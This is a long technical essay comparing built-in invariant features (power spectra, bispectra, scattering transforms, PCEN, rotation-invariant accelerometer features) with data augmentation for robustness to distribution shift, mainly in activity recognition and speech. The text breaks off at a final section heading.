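# Building Known Invariances into Features or Learning Them by Augmentation: Effects on Robustness to Distribution Shift

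## What invariance is, and which distribution shift it can answer

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of sensor readings. It is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input doesn't change the label. Invariance matters because the inputs a classifier receives in use often differ from those it was trained on, and engineers sometimes know in advance how they will differ. For example, a recording may start late, a microphone may be quieter, or someone may wear a sensor upside down. Engineers can build the invariance into the classifier's features or neural network layers, or they can train the classifier on artificially transformed data and let it learn the invariance. Researchers disagree about which works better.

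The mismatch is called distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. Napoli and Borin (2026) define it formally in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*. Each setting in which people gather data has its own joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y, and a shift is a change from one such distribution to another. They study activity recognition, in which software uses a phone's motion sensors to infer whether its owner is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. Earlier studies they cite report performance drops of up to about 40% when a model is applied to new users or a new dataset.

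### A signal that arrives changed

Activity recognition also supplies a convenient example. An accelerometer in a phone or watch measures acceleration, gravity included, along three perpendicular axes fixed to its case. Software cuts the stream of readings into short windows (128 readings each in UCI HAR, a standard dataset) and the classifier labels each window. Let s(t) stand for the three readings at time t with the device worn as it was in training. What reaches the classifier may instead be

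x(t) = a · R · s(t − τ)

where a is the gain, a positive factor that multiplies the whole signal, R is a rotation in three-dimensional space and τ is a delay. The classifier receives x and none of the three unknowns.

All three have ordinary physical causes. Maruyama (2025) points out in *Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition* that windows begin at different phases of a movement, people hold phones at any angle, and sensor calibration drifts. Rotations can also be discrete. Tang (2026) notes in *REFIT* that a box-shaped sensor fits its strap in 24 orientations. If someone gives a phone a half turn about its y axis before pocketing it, its x and z readings change sign and its y readings don't, even though the wearer moves exactly as before. Tang tested a network on a dataset whose subjects had put three of their nine sensors back on without guidance,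 and its accuracy on people absent from the training data was 0.547. Re-estimating the network's normalization statistics on the new data raised accuracy to 0.808. Estimating each sensor's rotation and undoing it first raised it to 0.955.

The possible changes (a, R, τ) form a group, a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. Applying (a₁, R₁, τ₁) and then (a₂, R₂, τ₂) has the same effect as the single transformation (a₂a₁, R₂R₁, τ₁ + τ₂). The transformation (1, I, 0), where I is the rotation by zero degrees, does nothing, and (1/a, R⁻¹, −τ) undoes (a, R, τ). The grouping of successive steps also makes no difference. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) lists these properties as the group axioms. The order of the steps may matter, as it does for rotations in three dimensions. All such rotations together form the group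 SO(3).

If g is a member of the group, g·x is the input that results when g acts on x. The orbit of x is the set of g·x for every g in the group. The orbit of a picture under quarter turns has at most four members. The orbit of the accelerometer window is a continuous family with five parameters: one for the gain, one for the delay and three for the rotation.

A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x, so it has one value on each orbit. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g acts on the output in some known way. For example, the overall size of a window is the square root of the sum of its squared readings. Rotating the device leaves this number unchanged, as does a delay (provided that readings pushed out at one end of the window re-enter at the other), but a gain of 2 doubles it. It is therefore invariant to rotation and delay and equivariant to gain. The average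 reading over the window is a three-component vector that points mostly along gravity and turns with the device, so it is equivariant to rotation. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the action on the output does nothing, as Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) observe in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*. The label "walking" should be invariant to the phone's rotation, whereas an estimate of the direction of travel in the phone's own axes should be equivariant to it.

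There are three ways to make a classifier invariant. A designer can compute features that are constant on each orbit, then train any ordinary classifier on them. Augmentation also uses an ordinary classifier but changes the training data. *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (2026) formulates this as drawing g at random from a probability distribution on the group and training on the pair (g·x, y) rather than (x, y). The coverage of the augmentation is the part of the group from which the designer draws. An equivariant network passes the transformation through its layers in a known way and removes it only in a last, invariant step. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein explain that the invariant step comes last because a network that stacked only invariant layers could represent strictly fewer functions. Invariant features and equivariant networks have their invariance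 before training starts, whereas a network trained by augmentation has only as much as it learns in training.

### Shifts along the orbit, and other shifts

Whether it is built in or learned, invariance addresses one kind of distribution shift, in which inputs move along their orbits. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes each input by a set of attributes, including the label. It assumes that the frequencies of the attributes change between training and use, while the process that turns attributes into inputs stays the same. Suppose one attribute is the phone's orientation. The training data may contain few upside-down phones (low-data drift), none (unseen data shift), or some that mostly belong to runners, so that a classifier can learn to take "upside down" as a sign of running (spurious correlation). The paper treats these as three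 separate shifts, and they are separate hazards for an ordinary classifier, but they are equivalent for a rotation-invariant one because only the input's position on its orbit has changed in each case.

Most of the shifts that trouble activity recognition are only partly changes of gain, rotation and delay, or not at all. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *HAROOD*, list differences between individuals, devices, environments and times of recording. A new user has a different gait, and no choice of gain, rotation and delay turns one person's stride into another's. Random noise is not in this group of transformations either. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) describes one test set with an activity, running, that was absent from the training data, another with a person who was absent from it, and a third from a different dataset with other sensor placements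 and some different activities. Even a classifier perfectly invariant to (a, R, τ) could not identify running, because it was never trained on that class.

Some shifts mix the two kinds. When a phone moves from the thigh to the upper arm, its axes turn, but the arm also moves differently from the thigh. Napoli and Borin measured how easily a simple classifier could tell from frequency features which setting a window came from, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). Changing only the body position, with the same people and devices, gave 0.912 on average. Changing the dataset while roughly keeping the position gave 0.781. These figures are based on six and four pairs of datasets, respectively, and they do not separate the effect of rotation from the other effects of position. Tang allows for the possibility that no transformation of the axes explains a move to another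 body location. If the estimated accuracy stays low after the correction, the method prompts the user to put the sensor back.

A change in how often each label occurs is easier to overlook, since every input may look familiar. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of walking windows and 20% of stair-climbing windows. Its overall error rate is 3.8% when there are nine walking windows for every stair-climbing window, and 11% when the two are equally common, although its error rate on each activity is the same. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, derive a general version of this result for problems in which the label causes the input, as an activity causes sensor readings. Under their model of shift, the loss of a predictor built on an invariant representation changes only because the label frequencies change. *GRIT* (2025) reaches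 a compatible result by splitting the test loss into parts. A predictor that ignores the unstable features eliminates the part due to direct shifts in them, but a change in the distribution of the stable features can still raise its loss.

### The transfer guarantee

For shifts along orbits, the benefit of invariance is a theorem with a very short proof. Let y(x) be the correct label of x, and let ℓ be any loss, that is, any measure of how bad a prediction is given the correct label. Suppose that f(g·x) = f(x) and y(g·x) = y(x). Then

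ℓ(f(g·x), y(g·x)) = ℓ(f(g·x), y(x)), because the label does not change;

ℓ(f(g·x), y(x)) = ℓ(f(x), y(x)), because the classifier is invariant;

E[ℓ(f(g·x), y(g·x))] = E[ℓ(f(x), y(x))], on averaging over inputs and transformations.

The expected loss on transformed data equals the expected loss on the original data. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this means the error rate stays the same. Maruyama (2025), *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition*, proves a version of this result for accelerometer and gyroscope windows under delays and gains. It holds for any predictor that takes the invariant features as input.

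The proof holds for any distribution of g. Maruyama draws g independently of the input, but the first two lines of the proof hold for each input and each g separately, before any averaging, so g may even vary with the label, as it did for the upside-down runners. The designer therefore doesn't need to know which orientations people will favor. Augmentation has no such guarantee built in, because someone has to choose the distribution from which to draw g.

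Under the theorem, the error stays constant, but it can be high. A classifier that answers "walking" to every input is perfectly invariant, and Wang and Veitch have to exclude such constant representations by asking for the invariant representation that best predicts the label. Non-constant features can also fail, because invariance requires one value on each orbit but allows different orbits to share it. Features that merge a walking orbit with a stair-climbing orbit meet every condition of the theorem and still lead to the same mistakes at every orientation.

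In *Rotation-Invariant Multi-IMU Activity Recognition under Independent Per-Location Orientation Shifts*, Baek, Chai and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with TRI-HAR, a network that is invariant by construction to a separate rotation of each sensor on the body. They tested it on people absent from the training data, first with the sensors as recorded and then with a random rotation applied to each one. The table compares it with MLP-HAR, a conventional network trained without rotated copies of the data. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, an average over activities that penalizes both missed and false detections.

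| Dataset | TRI-HAR, as recorded | TRI-HAR, rotated | MLP-HAR, as recorded | MLP-HAR, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 83.64 | 83.64 | 80.08 | 28.52 |
| DSADS | 89.07 | 89.07 | 83.23 | 22.55 |
| Opportunity | 38.06 | 38.06 | 42.01 | 5.45 |
| RealDISP | 91.94 | 91.94 | 88.49 | 39.70 |

TRI-HAR's scores in the two conditions match to two decimal places on all four datasets. On Opportunity, however, that score is poor, and the conventional network does better with the sensors as recorded. Invariance to rotation also did not remove the differences between people, as TRI-HAR's scores had standard deviations of roughly four to six points across the groups of test subjects.

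The guarantee rests on three premises: the test shift stays inside the group, the label does not depend on what the invariance removes, and the invariance is exact. Much of the disagreement between advocates of the three routes is about how often these hold outside a proof. (A further dispute, whether enough data and compute make built-in invariance unnecessary, concerns how a model comes by its invariance.)

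A shift can easily fall outside the group the designer chose. Baek and colleagues also built a variant of their network that is invariant to one rotation shared by all the sensors. When each sensor turned independently, as happens when people strap them on one by one, that variant lost between 16.80 and 50.95 points of macro-F1, depending on the dataset. Tang models moving a watch to the other wrist as a reflection, which no rotation can reproduce. A sensor whose zero level has drifted adds a constant to each axis, which (a, R, τ) cannot express either. The designer could enlarge the group to include such offsets, but invariance to them would erase the average reading, and with it most of the information about gravity.

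An invariance can remove information that the label depends on, such as the direction of gravity. A phone fixed at the waist registers gravity along one axis when its wearer stands and along another when the wearer lies down. Rotating the "standing" signal by 90 degrees can make it look just like "lying", so g·x no longer has the same label as x. Wang and Veitch call a transformation label-preserving if it has the same effect as a change in the nuisance factors alone. In their example of retinal photographs, changing the lighting preserves the label, but changing the number of damaged blood vessels does not. Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task, and the same rotation is harmless if the classifier only has to separate walking from running.

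Exactness is a matter of degree in practice. For TRI-HAR, Baek and colleagues report a relative invariance error below 10⁻¹⁰, which no user would ever notice. For cases where the features ψ are only roughly invariant, Maruyama proves that the expected loss changes by at most

L_ℓ · L · E‖ψ(g·x) − ψ(x)‖

where the last factor is the average distance that the transformation moves the features, L limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as the features move, and L_ℓ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The bound applies to smooth losses. It does not apply to the error rate itself, because an input near the boundary between two classes can change its label after an arbitrarily small movement. Delays are a case in point. Maruyama's proof uses circular shifts, in which the readings that leave the window at one end return at the other, but a real recording that starts late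 loses those readings and picks up new ones.

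## The case for invariant features: removing time shifts and gain

Engineers who build invariance into features argue that what is known exactly should not be estimated from data. If a recording starts late, simple arithmetic gives the effect on every reading, and no training set can improve on it. Kondor applies this argument to images in *A novel set of rotationally and translationally invariant features for images*, since an object's position and orientation in an image are properties of the representation, not of the object. A learning algorithm can average over these differences when data are abundant, but Kondor holds that with few examples it cannot generalize well unless the invariances are taken into account explicitly. Levin adds in *Blind Normalization of Speech from Different Channels and Speakers* that if the features stay the same when the microphone or telephone line changes,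 the speech recognizer that uses them does not have to be retrained.

Andén and Mallat (2013), who advocate built-in invariance in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, recommend it only where the designer knows the type of variation beforehand. Where the variation is unknown or much more complex, they would learn it from examples, and they call the two approaches complementary. Kondor, another advocate, concedes that most invariant features lose information, and that in character recognition ignoring the invariance has often worked better than risking that loss. Useful invariant features must therefore also differ from one orbit to the next. Features that do so are called complete, and they exist for time shifts.

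### What a delay does to a signal

Take a window of N readings, x[0] to x[N−1]. The discrete Fourier transform describes it as a sum of waves and gives a complex number y[k] for the wave that completes k cycles in the window. The magnitude of y[k] is the strength of that wave, and its phase (its angle) fixes where in its cycle the wave starts. Bendory, Boumal and colleagues (2017), in *Bispectrum Inversion with Application to Multireference Alignment*, start from the effect of a circular delay of s readings, which turns y[k] into

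y[k] · e^(−2πiks/N)

The extra factor has magnitude 1, so a delay changes only the phase of each y[k]. The power spectrum, P[k] = |y[k]|², is therefore invariant to delay.

The autocorrelation is invariant too. To compute it, multiply the window by a copy of itself delayed by m readings and add up the products:

c[m] = Σ x[n] · x[n−m]

Delaying the whole signal doesn't change its autocorrelation, because the signal and its shifted copy move together, which only reorders the terms in the sum of their products. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, so the two contain the same information.

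However, the autocorrelation and power spectrum merge orbits that a classifier may need to keep apart. Let u = (1, 2, 0, 0) and v = (2, 1, 0, 0). The other circular shifts of u are (0, 1, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 1), so v is not a delayed copy of u. The autocorrelation of u is 1² + 2² = 5 at lag 0, 2 · 1 = 2 at lag 1, 0 at lag 2 and 2 at lag 3. The autocorrelation of v is also (5, 2, 0, 2), and both power spectra are (9, 5, 1, 5). They match because v is a shifted copy of u played backwards, and reversing a real-valued signal never changes its autocorrelation. A classifier that receives only the power spectrum of a whole recording therefore cannot tell a sound that starts abruptly and fades from the same sound reversed, which swells and stops abruptly. There are other ambiguities besides time reversal, and Bendory and colleagues note that almost no one-dimensional signal can be determined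 uniquely from its power spectrum.

### The bispectrum

Multiplying three copies of the signal instead of two repairs this. One such sum is Σ x[n]² · x[n+1]. For u it is 1² · 2 + 2² · 0 = 2, and for v it is 2² · 1 + 1² · 0 = 4. A delay still only reorders the terms, so the sum is invariant, but it squares the earlier reading of each pair and not the later one, which makes it sensitive to the direction of time. The triple correlation collects these sums for all pairs of lags,

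Σ x[n] · x[n−m₁] · x[n+m₂]

and its Fourier transform is the bispectrum:

B[k₁, k₂] = y[k₁] · y[k₂]* · y[k₂−k₁]

The star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase. A delay of s adds −k₁, +k₂ and −(k₂−k₁) to the three phases, in units of 2πs/N, and these sum to zero. *Selective Disk Bispectrum* (2025) explains that the overall phase that depends on the starting time cancels, while the phase of each wave relative to the others remains. In the example, B[1, 2] is 3 + 4i for u and every delayed copy of u, but 3 − 4i for v.

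Bendory and colleagues prove that for windows of N readings, with N at least five, the bispectrum determines the signal up to a circular shift if the signal contains enough frequencies. A real-valued signal meets this condition if its non-zero Fourier coefficients run without a gap from k = 1 to some K between N/3 and (N−1)/2. The features then discard only the starting time. This answers Kondor's worry about lost information, at least for signals without noise.

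The bispectrum is larger than the power spectrum and more sensitive to noise. A window of 128 readings has 65 distinct values in its power spectrum and 16,384 entries in its bispectrum, though many of those are duplicates. Each entry is a product of three terms, which amplifies noise. Bendory and colleagues study how to reconstruct one signal from many noisy copies with unknown delays. When the noise is strong, the number of copies needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the noise level for the power spectrum and the sixth power for the bispectrum, so doubling the noise requires 16 and 64 times as many copies, respectively. A classifier labeling a single window has no other copies to average. The alternative, estimating each copy's delay by matching it to a template and then undoing the delay, fails below a critical signal-to-noise ratio.

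### Small time-warps and the scattering transform

Real signals rarely repeat exactly after a delay. A speaker stretches a vowel, or someone walks slightly faster than the day before. If a recording plays 2% slower, a tone at 100 Hz moves to 98 Hz, which hardly matters, but one at 4,000 Hz moves to 3,920 Hz. If the higher tone's spectral peak is narrower than 80 Hz, the new peak doesn't overlap the old one. A classifier that compares the two spectra frequency by frequency then measures as large a difference as it would for an unrelated sound.

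Andén and Mallat turn this into a definition. Let x_τ(t) = x(t − τ(t)) be a copy of x whose delay τ(t) varies over time, and let τ′(t) be the rate at which the delay changes. Features Φ are stable to time-warps if there is a constant C such that, for every signal and every warp with |τ′(t)| below 1,

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_τ)‖ ≤ C · sup|τ′(t)| · ‖x‖

Stable features are automatically shift-invariant because a constant delay has τ′ = 0, but the condition also requires a small warp to have a small effect. Fourier magnitudes don't meet this requirement. Mallat (2011) calculates in *Group Invariant Scattering* that when a wave is stretched slightly, the change in its Fourier magnitudes is proportional to its frequency, so no single C bounds the change at all frequencies. The autocorrelation has the same defect, and so does the bispectrum, because B[k, k] is the power spectrum multiplied by y[0]. Moving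 each signal to a standard starting time doesn't fix the problem either, according to *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012).

Audio engineers have long used the mel spectrogram as a partial remedy. It adds up the energy in frequency bands that widen toward high frequencies, so a shift of 80 Hz makes little difference inside a band several hundred hertz wide. However, Andén and Mallat show that averaging over such a band is nearly the same as averaging the band's output over time, which erases fast events such as a note's attack or vibrato. Mel spectrograms therefore usually use windows of only about 25 milliseconds.

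The scattering transform keeps the wide bands and recovers what the averaging erases. It begins by convolving the signal with a set of wavelets, short oscillations that each respond to one frequency band. Let ψ₁ be one of them. The output x ⋆ ψ₁ still moves when the signal moves, and averaging it directly would be useless because a wavelet's output oscillates around zero and averages to zero. The next step therefore takes the modulus, |x ⋆ ψ₁|, a slowly varying envelope that measures how much of that frequency band is present at each moment. Averaging the envelope with a smooth window φ of duration T gives the first-order coefficients:

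S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ

These are close to mel-spectrogram values. To recover the fast changes of the envelope, the transform treats the envelope as a new signal and repeats the procedure with a second wavelet ψ₂:

S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

For example, if ψ₁ selects the band around a violin's pitch, ψ₂ can select the rate at which the loudness in that band fluctuates. Further rounds are possible. The structure resembles a convolutional neural network, but the designer fixes all the filters, so none are learned.

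Mallat proves that the distance a warp moves these features is at most a constant times

‖x‖ · (max|τ(t)| / T + a term that depends only on how fast the delay changes)

if T is measured in suitable units and the number of rounds is fixed. For a pure delay the second term is zero and the first is the delay divided by the window's duration. A delay of 10 milliseconds contributes 0.4 when T is 25 milliseconds and 0.01 when T is one second. The designer thus sets the range of shifts to remove by choosing T. Shifts much shorter than T nearly disappear, and longer ones remain visible as changes in the coefficients from one window to the next. *Joint Time-Frequency Scattering* (2018) makes the same point about the mel spectrogram. The invariance is approximate, so the exact transfer guarantee does not apply, but the theorem limits the feature movement that appears in Maruyama's bound for roughly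 invariant features.

A longer window moves information into the higher-order coefficients. On recorded speech, Andén and Mallat found that first-order coefficients held 94.5% of the signal's energy when the window T was 23 milliseconds. At 370 milliseconds, they held only 34.9%, and second-order coefficients held 53.3%.

They then tested whether the features retain enough information for classification. The first task was to assign 1,000 music clips to ten genres, and the second was to identify speech sounds in segments with known boundaries. For both tasks, they fed the coefficients to a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

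| Features | Genre error (T = 740 ms) | Speech-sound error (T = 32 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| First and second order | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| First to third order | 10.6% | 18.1% |

Second-order coefficients helped far more with the long window, as expected from the energy figures. The best window length depends on the task. With conventional mel features, lengthening the window from 23 to 740 milliseconds reduced the genre error from 20.2% to 18.0% but raised the speech-sound error from 18.5% to 60.5%, because many speech sounds are brief.

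Andén and Mallat also wanted some invariance to pitch but did not know how much each task needed, so they let the classifier learn the amount from the training data. Together with using wavelets of two bandwidths, this lowered the errors to 8.6% and 15.9%, compared with 9.4% and 16.7% for the best earlier methods. The margins are small (the genre error varied by about two points across test splits), and Andén and Mallat mention statistical flaws in the genre dataset. The experiments are good evidence that features can be shift-invariant and still informative, but weaker evidence of robustness, since nobody deliberately shifted or warped the test recordings.

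### Removing gain

Gain is easier to remove. Dividing the window by its overall size, or norm, cancels the gain a exactly:

a · x / ‖a · x‖ = x / ‖x‖

Circular delays do not change the norm, so a designer can combine division by the norm with the shift-invariant features above. Doubling u to (2, 4, 0, 0) changes its power spectrum from (9, 5, 1, 5) to (36, 20, 4, 20). Dividing each spectrum by its total gives (0.45, 0.25, 0.05, 0.25) both times.

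Scattering coefficients also scale in proportion to a. To cancel this gain, Andén and Mallat divide each first-order coefficient by the local average of |x|, and each second-order coefficient by the first-order coefficient it came from. The second division also cancels the effect of a microphone that boosts some frequencies, provided that its response is roughly constant within each band, because the microphone then multiplies S₁ and S₂ in that band by nearly the same factor. For the first-order coefficients, the designer can average |x| over a longer stretch than T, so that the features lose the overall loudness but keep short-term changes in loudness. Andén and Mallat averaged over the whole segment for this reason in the speech-sound experiment.

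Speech engineers traditionally use the logarithm instead. Let E(t, f) be the energy at time t in frequency band f. If a microphone multiplies the energy in band f by a constant c(f), then

log(c(f) · E(t, f)) = log c(f) + log E(t, f)

and the unknown factor has become an unknown constant. Subtracting the average over time removes it, since the average contains the same constant. Cepstral mean normalization is this subtraction applied to cepstral coefficients, which are a linear transformation of the log spectrum. It removes a uniform gain and any fixed coloring by the microphone, along with the speaker's own average spectrum.

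Liu, Stern and colleagues tested mean subtraction in *Efficient Cepstral Normalization for Robust Speech Recognition* (1993), using dictated newspaper sentences recorded with microphones unknown to the recognizer, including telephone handsets and speakerphones. The subtraction helped almost as much as a correction learned from simultaneous recordings with pairs of microphones. It required almost no computation and did not harm recognition with the original microphone. The error rate was still 21.4%, and adding the learned correction reduced it to 16.2%. They had expected such a gap because subtracting a mean cannot undo the combined effect of a microphone's coloring and background noise.

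### Per-channel energy normalization

A device that listens all the time can't subtract the mean of a whole sentence until the sentence ends, and the gain may change partway through, for example when the speaker walks away. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, also objected to the logarithm because it tends to minus infinity as the energy approaches zero and uses much of its range for near-silence, probably the least informative part of the signal. They replaced it with per-channel energy normalization (PCEN), which divides the energy in each frequency band by a running average of that band's recent energy.

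The running average M is updated at every time step:

M(t, f) = (1 − s) · M(t−1, f) + s · E(t, f)

The smoothing coefficient s determines how quickly M follows the energy. Wang and colleagues set s to 0.025, which corresponds to a memory of about 40 steps, or 0.4 seconds. The complete formula is

PCEN(t, f) = ( E(t, f) / (ε + M(t, f))^α + δ )^r − δ^r

The division removes the gain, because a louder recording raises E and M alike. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gain is removed, and ε (10⁻⁶) prevents division by zero. The other two parameters replace the logarithm. The exponent r, set to 0.5, compresses large values as a square root would, and the offset δ, set to 2, flattens the curve near zero so that it doesn't exaggerate faint fluctuations. Subtracting δ^r at the end maps silence to zero.

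Lostanlen, Salamon and colleagues (2019), in *Per-Channel Energy Normalization*, calculated how much a change in gain affects the quotient. If every energy is multiplied by C, the quotient is multiplied by about C^(1−α) wherever M is well above ε. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.98, so a hundredfold change in energy changes the quotient by a factor of 100^0.02, or about 1.10. With α = 1 and ε = 0, the quotient would be exactly invariant to gain and to any fixed coloring by the room or microphone that leaves no audible frequency at zero. With a positive ε, the invariance weakens in near-silent bands, where the quotient grows with C.

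PCEN is closely related to mean subtraction. The quotient equals the exponential of log E − α · log(ε + M), so it subtracts most of the log of a running average and then undoes the logarithm. Like the window T in scattering, the memory of M determines which variation is treated as a nuisance. The average absorbs steady noise and slow changes in loudness, while sudden events such as the start of a word stand out. Lostanlen and colleagues recommend different settings for different sounds. For bird calls recorded outdoors, they shortened the memory to 60 milliseconds and lowered α to 0.8.

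Wang and colleagues tested PCEN on a small convolutional network that detects the phrase "Ok Google". Their study compares built-in invariance with augmentation on the same task. The baseline features were log-mel energies (the logarithm of a mel spectrogram), improved by a noise-subtraction step. They trained all the networks on speech with artificial noise and reverberation. For some networks, they also used multi-loudness training, which rescales each utterance to a random level within a 30-decibel range, a thousandfold range in power. The test recordings came from real settings, such as a moving car, that did not overlap with the training conditions.

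In the car, log-mel features without multi-loudness training did worst, and adding that training clearly improved them. PCEN did better still, even without the training. At one false alarm per ten hours, PCEN missed the phrase about 14 percentage points less often than log-mel with multi-loudness training. Adding the training to PCEN made little difference on this test, as one would expect if PCEN had already removed most of the variation in loudness.

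Wang and colleagues then let the network learn α, δ and r separately for each frequency band, together with a mixture of a slow and a fast running average. This version beat fixed PCEN at distances of 0.8 and 5 meters. Both versions also beat log-mel on clean speech close to the microphone, so robustness did not worsen performance in ordinary use. The learned version needed multi-loudness training, because training favors gain normalization only when the examples vary in level.

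This is strong evidence that removing gain can work better than augmenting for it, but invariance may not account for all 14 points. PCEN also suppresses steady noise, emphasizes the starts of words and replaces the logarithm, and the experiment changed all of these at once. The network was also small, so that it could run constantly on a phone. Wang and colleagues give this limited capacity as a reason for rethinking the features, and a larger network might have learned more from the augmented data. Later results on other tasks are mixed, including those in *Parameterized Channel Normalization for Far-Field Deep Speaker Verification* (Liu, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2021). *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025) proposes adjusting PCEN's parameters continuously during use.

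## The case for invariant features: removing rotation, alone and with shift and gain

Rotation is harder to remove than delay or gain because it mixes a signal's channels. If a phone makes a quarter turn about its z axis, readings move from the x axis to the y axis, and after an eighth of a turn each of these axes records a mix of both. Computing a separate power spectrum for each axis, which removes a delay, therefore does not remove rotation.

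What rotation leaves alone is the inner product, the sum of the products of two vectors' coordinates. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is its transpose, so for any two vectors u and v

(Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = uᵀv = u · v

The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, and the inner product of two vectors of known length gives the angle between them. Designers have built features from lengths alone, from inner products between readings, and from readings rotated to a standard orientation. Lengths alone keep the least of the signal, and rotated readings keep the most.

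### Lengths

The simplest feature replaces each three-axis reading with its length, √(x² + y² + z²). Ngo, Makihara and colleagues (2014), in *Orientation-Compensative Signal Registration for Owner Authentication Using an Accelerometer*, give a one-line proof of its invariance, using the identity above with u = v. Computing the length requires no calibration or estimate of the phone's orientation. The proof applies to each reading separately, so R may even change from one reading to the next, as when a phone turns over in a loose pocket. According to Sprager and Juric (2015), in *Inertial Sensor-Based Gait Recognition*, early systems for recognizing people by their walk relied on the length because it is invariant to orientation.

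Keeping only the length of each acceleration reading reduces three numbers to one. The reading (1, 0, 0) followed by (0, 1, 0) has lengths 1 and 1, and so does (1, 0, 0) followed by itself, although the acceleration turned by 90 degrees in the first case and did not change in the second. Sprager and Juric call the loss of discriminating information significant. *Robust In-the-Wild Exercise Recognition from a Single Wearable* (2025) adds that the length captures the intensity of a movement but not the orientation of the limb. The length scored lowest of the feature sets that Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and Van Hoecke (2024) compared in *Left-Right Swapping and Upper-Lower Limb Pairing*.

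Lengths combine easily with the features that remove delay and gain. Maruyama divides each sensor's window by its norm, takes the length of every reading, and keeps the Fourier magnitudes of that series at the 24 lowest non-zero frequencies. To test this on UCI HAR, Maruyama left the training data unchanged and applied a circular delay of up to 18 readings, a gain between 0.7 and 1.4 for each sensor, and random rotations to every test window. Maruyama used the same simple linear classifier for every feature set.

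| Features | Accuracy on transformed test data |
|---|---|
| Raw readings | 17.7% |
| Invariant to delay and gain | 44.1% |
| Invariant to delay and rotation | 59.0% |
| Invariant to all three, plus each sensor's overall strength | 64.2% |

The gap between the first and last rows is large, but the raw baseline does about as well as guessing among six activities. The experiment shows that a linear classifier with neither invariant features nor augmentation fails under these shifts, and that invariance recovers much of its accuracy. It doesn't compare invariance with augmentation, because none of the classifiers were trained on transformed copies. The last feature set is also not fully invariant, since a gain changes the two strength values.

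A designer can recover some direction by bringing in a second vector that turns with the phone. Many phones report gravity separately from the acceleration due to movement. If ĝ is a vector of length 1 along gravity and a is the acceleration, then

a_vert = a · ĝ and a_horiz = ‖a − a_vert · ĝ‖

are the vertical and horizontal parts of the movement, and neither depends on how the phone is turned. Hizeh, Alshaibani and colleagues (2026) use these two signals, together with three lengths, in *Prayer-Gait-Auth*, a study of whether phones can recognize people from how they move in prayer. Their 95 participants carried their own phones in a trouser pocket during the nightly congregational prayers of Ramadan. As an alternative, Hizeh and colleagues used each phone's estimate of its own orientation to express the full signals along fixed directions: up, toward Mecca and to the left.

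In tests on whole sessions left out of enrollment, the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) was 7.62% with the invariant signals and 7.81% with the fixed directions. The compass directions that the invariant signals discard therefore helped little with this task. Both error rates may be too low because, as Hizeh and colleagues warn, each participant used a different phone and the classifier may partly have recognized the phones.

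### Inner products between readings

Gravity is only one possible partner for an inner product. Readings taken at different times can also serve as partners for each other. Write the N readings of a window as the columns of a 3 × N matrix X. The Gram matrix G = XᵀX contains every inner product between two readings, with the squared lengths on its diagonal. Rotating the device turns X into RX, and

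(RX)ᵀ(RX) = XᵀRᵀRX = XᵀX

Unlike the proof for lengths, this proof requires R to be the same throughout the window. But the Gram matrix loses very little information, because if two windows have the same Gram matrix, one is a rotated copy of the other or of the other's mirror image.

The Gram matrix is large, though. A window of 128 readings contains 384 numbers, but its Gram matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, so in practice designers use only some of them. In *Activity Recognition Invariant to Sensor Orientation with Wearable Motion Sensors*, Yurtman and Barshan (2017) compute nine numbers at each time step. These are the lengths of three vectors (the reading, its change since the previous step, and the change in that change), the angles between successive vectors of each kind, and the angles between the axes about which those vectors turn. They stopped at second differences because the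 last of these angles were already noisy.

Another selection keeps the inner products of readings separated by each of a range of lags, and arranges them as an image with time along one side and lag along the other. *Wearable Device-Based Gait Recognition Using Angle Embedded Gait Dynamic Images* (Zhao and Zhou, 2017) replaces these inner products with angles. The angle for time t and lag m is measured at the reading at t, between the directions to the readings at t − m and t + m. It is invariant to rotation, gain and drift in the sensor's zero level. It therefore loses information about gravity and describes only the shape of the path that the readings trace.

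Neither image is invariant to delay, because the image shifts sideways if the recording starts later. Zhao and Zhou therefore detect where each stride begins and cut the images there. On the task of identifying 744 people, their full method outperformed a version with overlapping fixed windows instead of stride detection by 56.4%, and a version with inner products instead of angles by 18.5%. The sensors sat at fixed positions on the waist, so these results provide little evidence about rotation, but they do show how much an uncorrected delay can reduce the performance of a feature that is perfectly invariant to rotation.

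Some newer systems also use inner products internally. The network of Baek and colleagues, whose scores did not change at all under rotation, computes them between learned features and a learned set of axes that rotates with those features. For a point cloud (a set of points on an object's surface), the usual counterparts are the distances and angles between points, which also do not change when the object's position changes. For images, a designer can build an orientation histogram by counting how many edges run in each direction. Turning the picture by 30 degrees shifts the histogram by 30 degrees, and methods that remove a delay from a signal can then remove this shift.

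### Alignment to the principal axes

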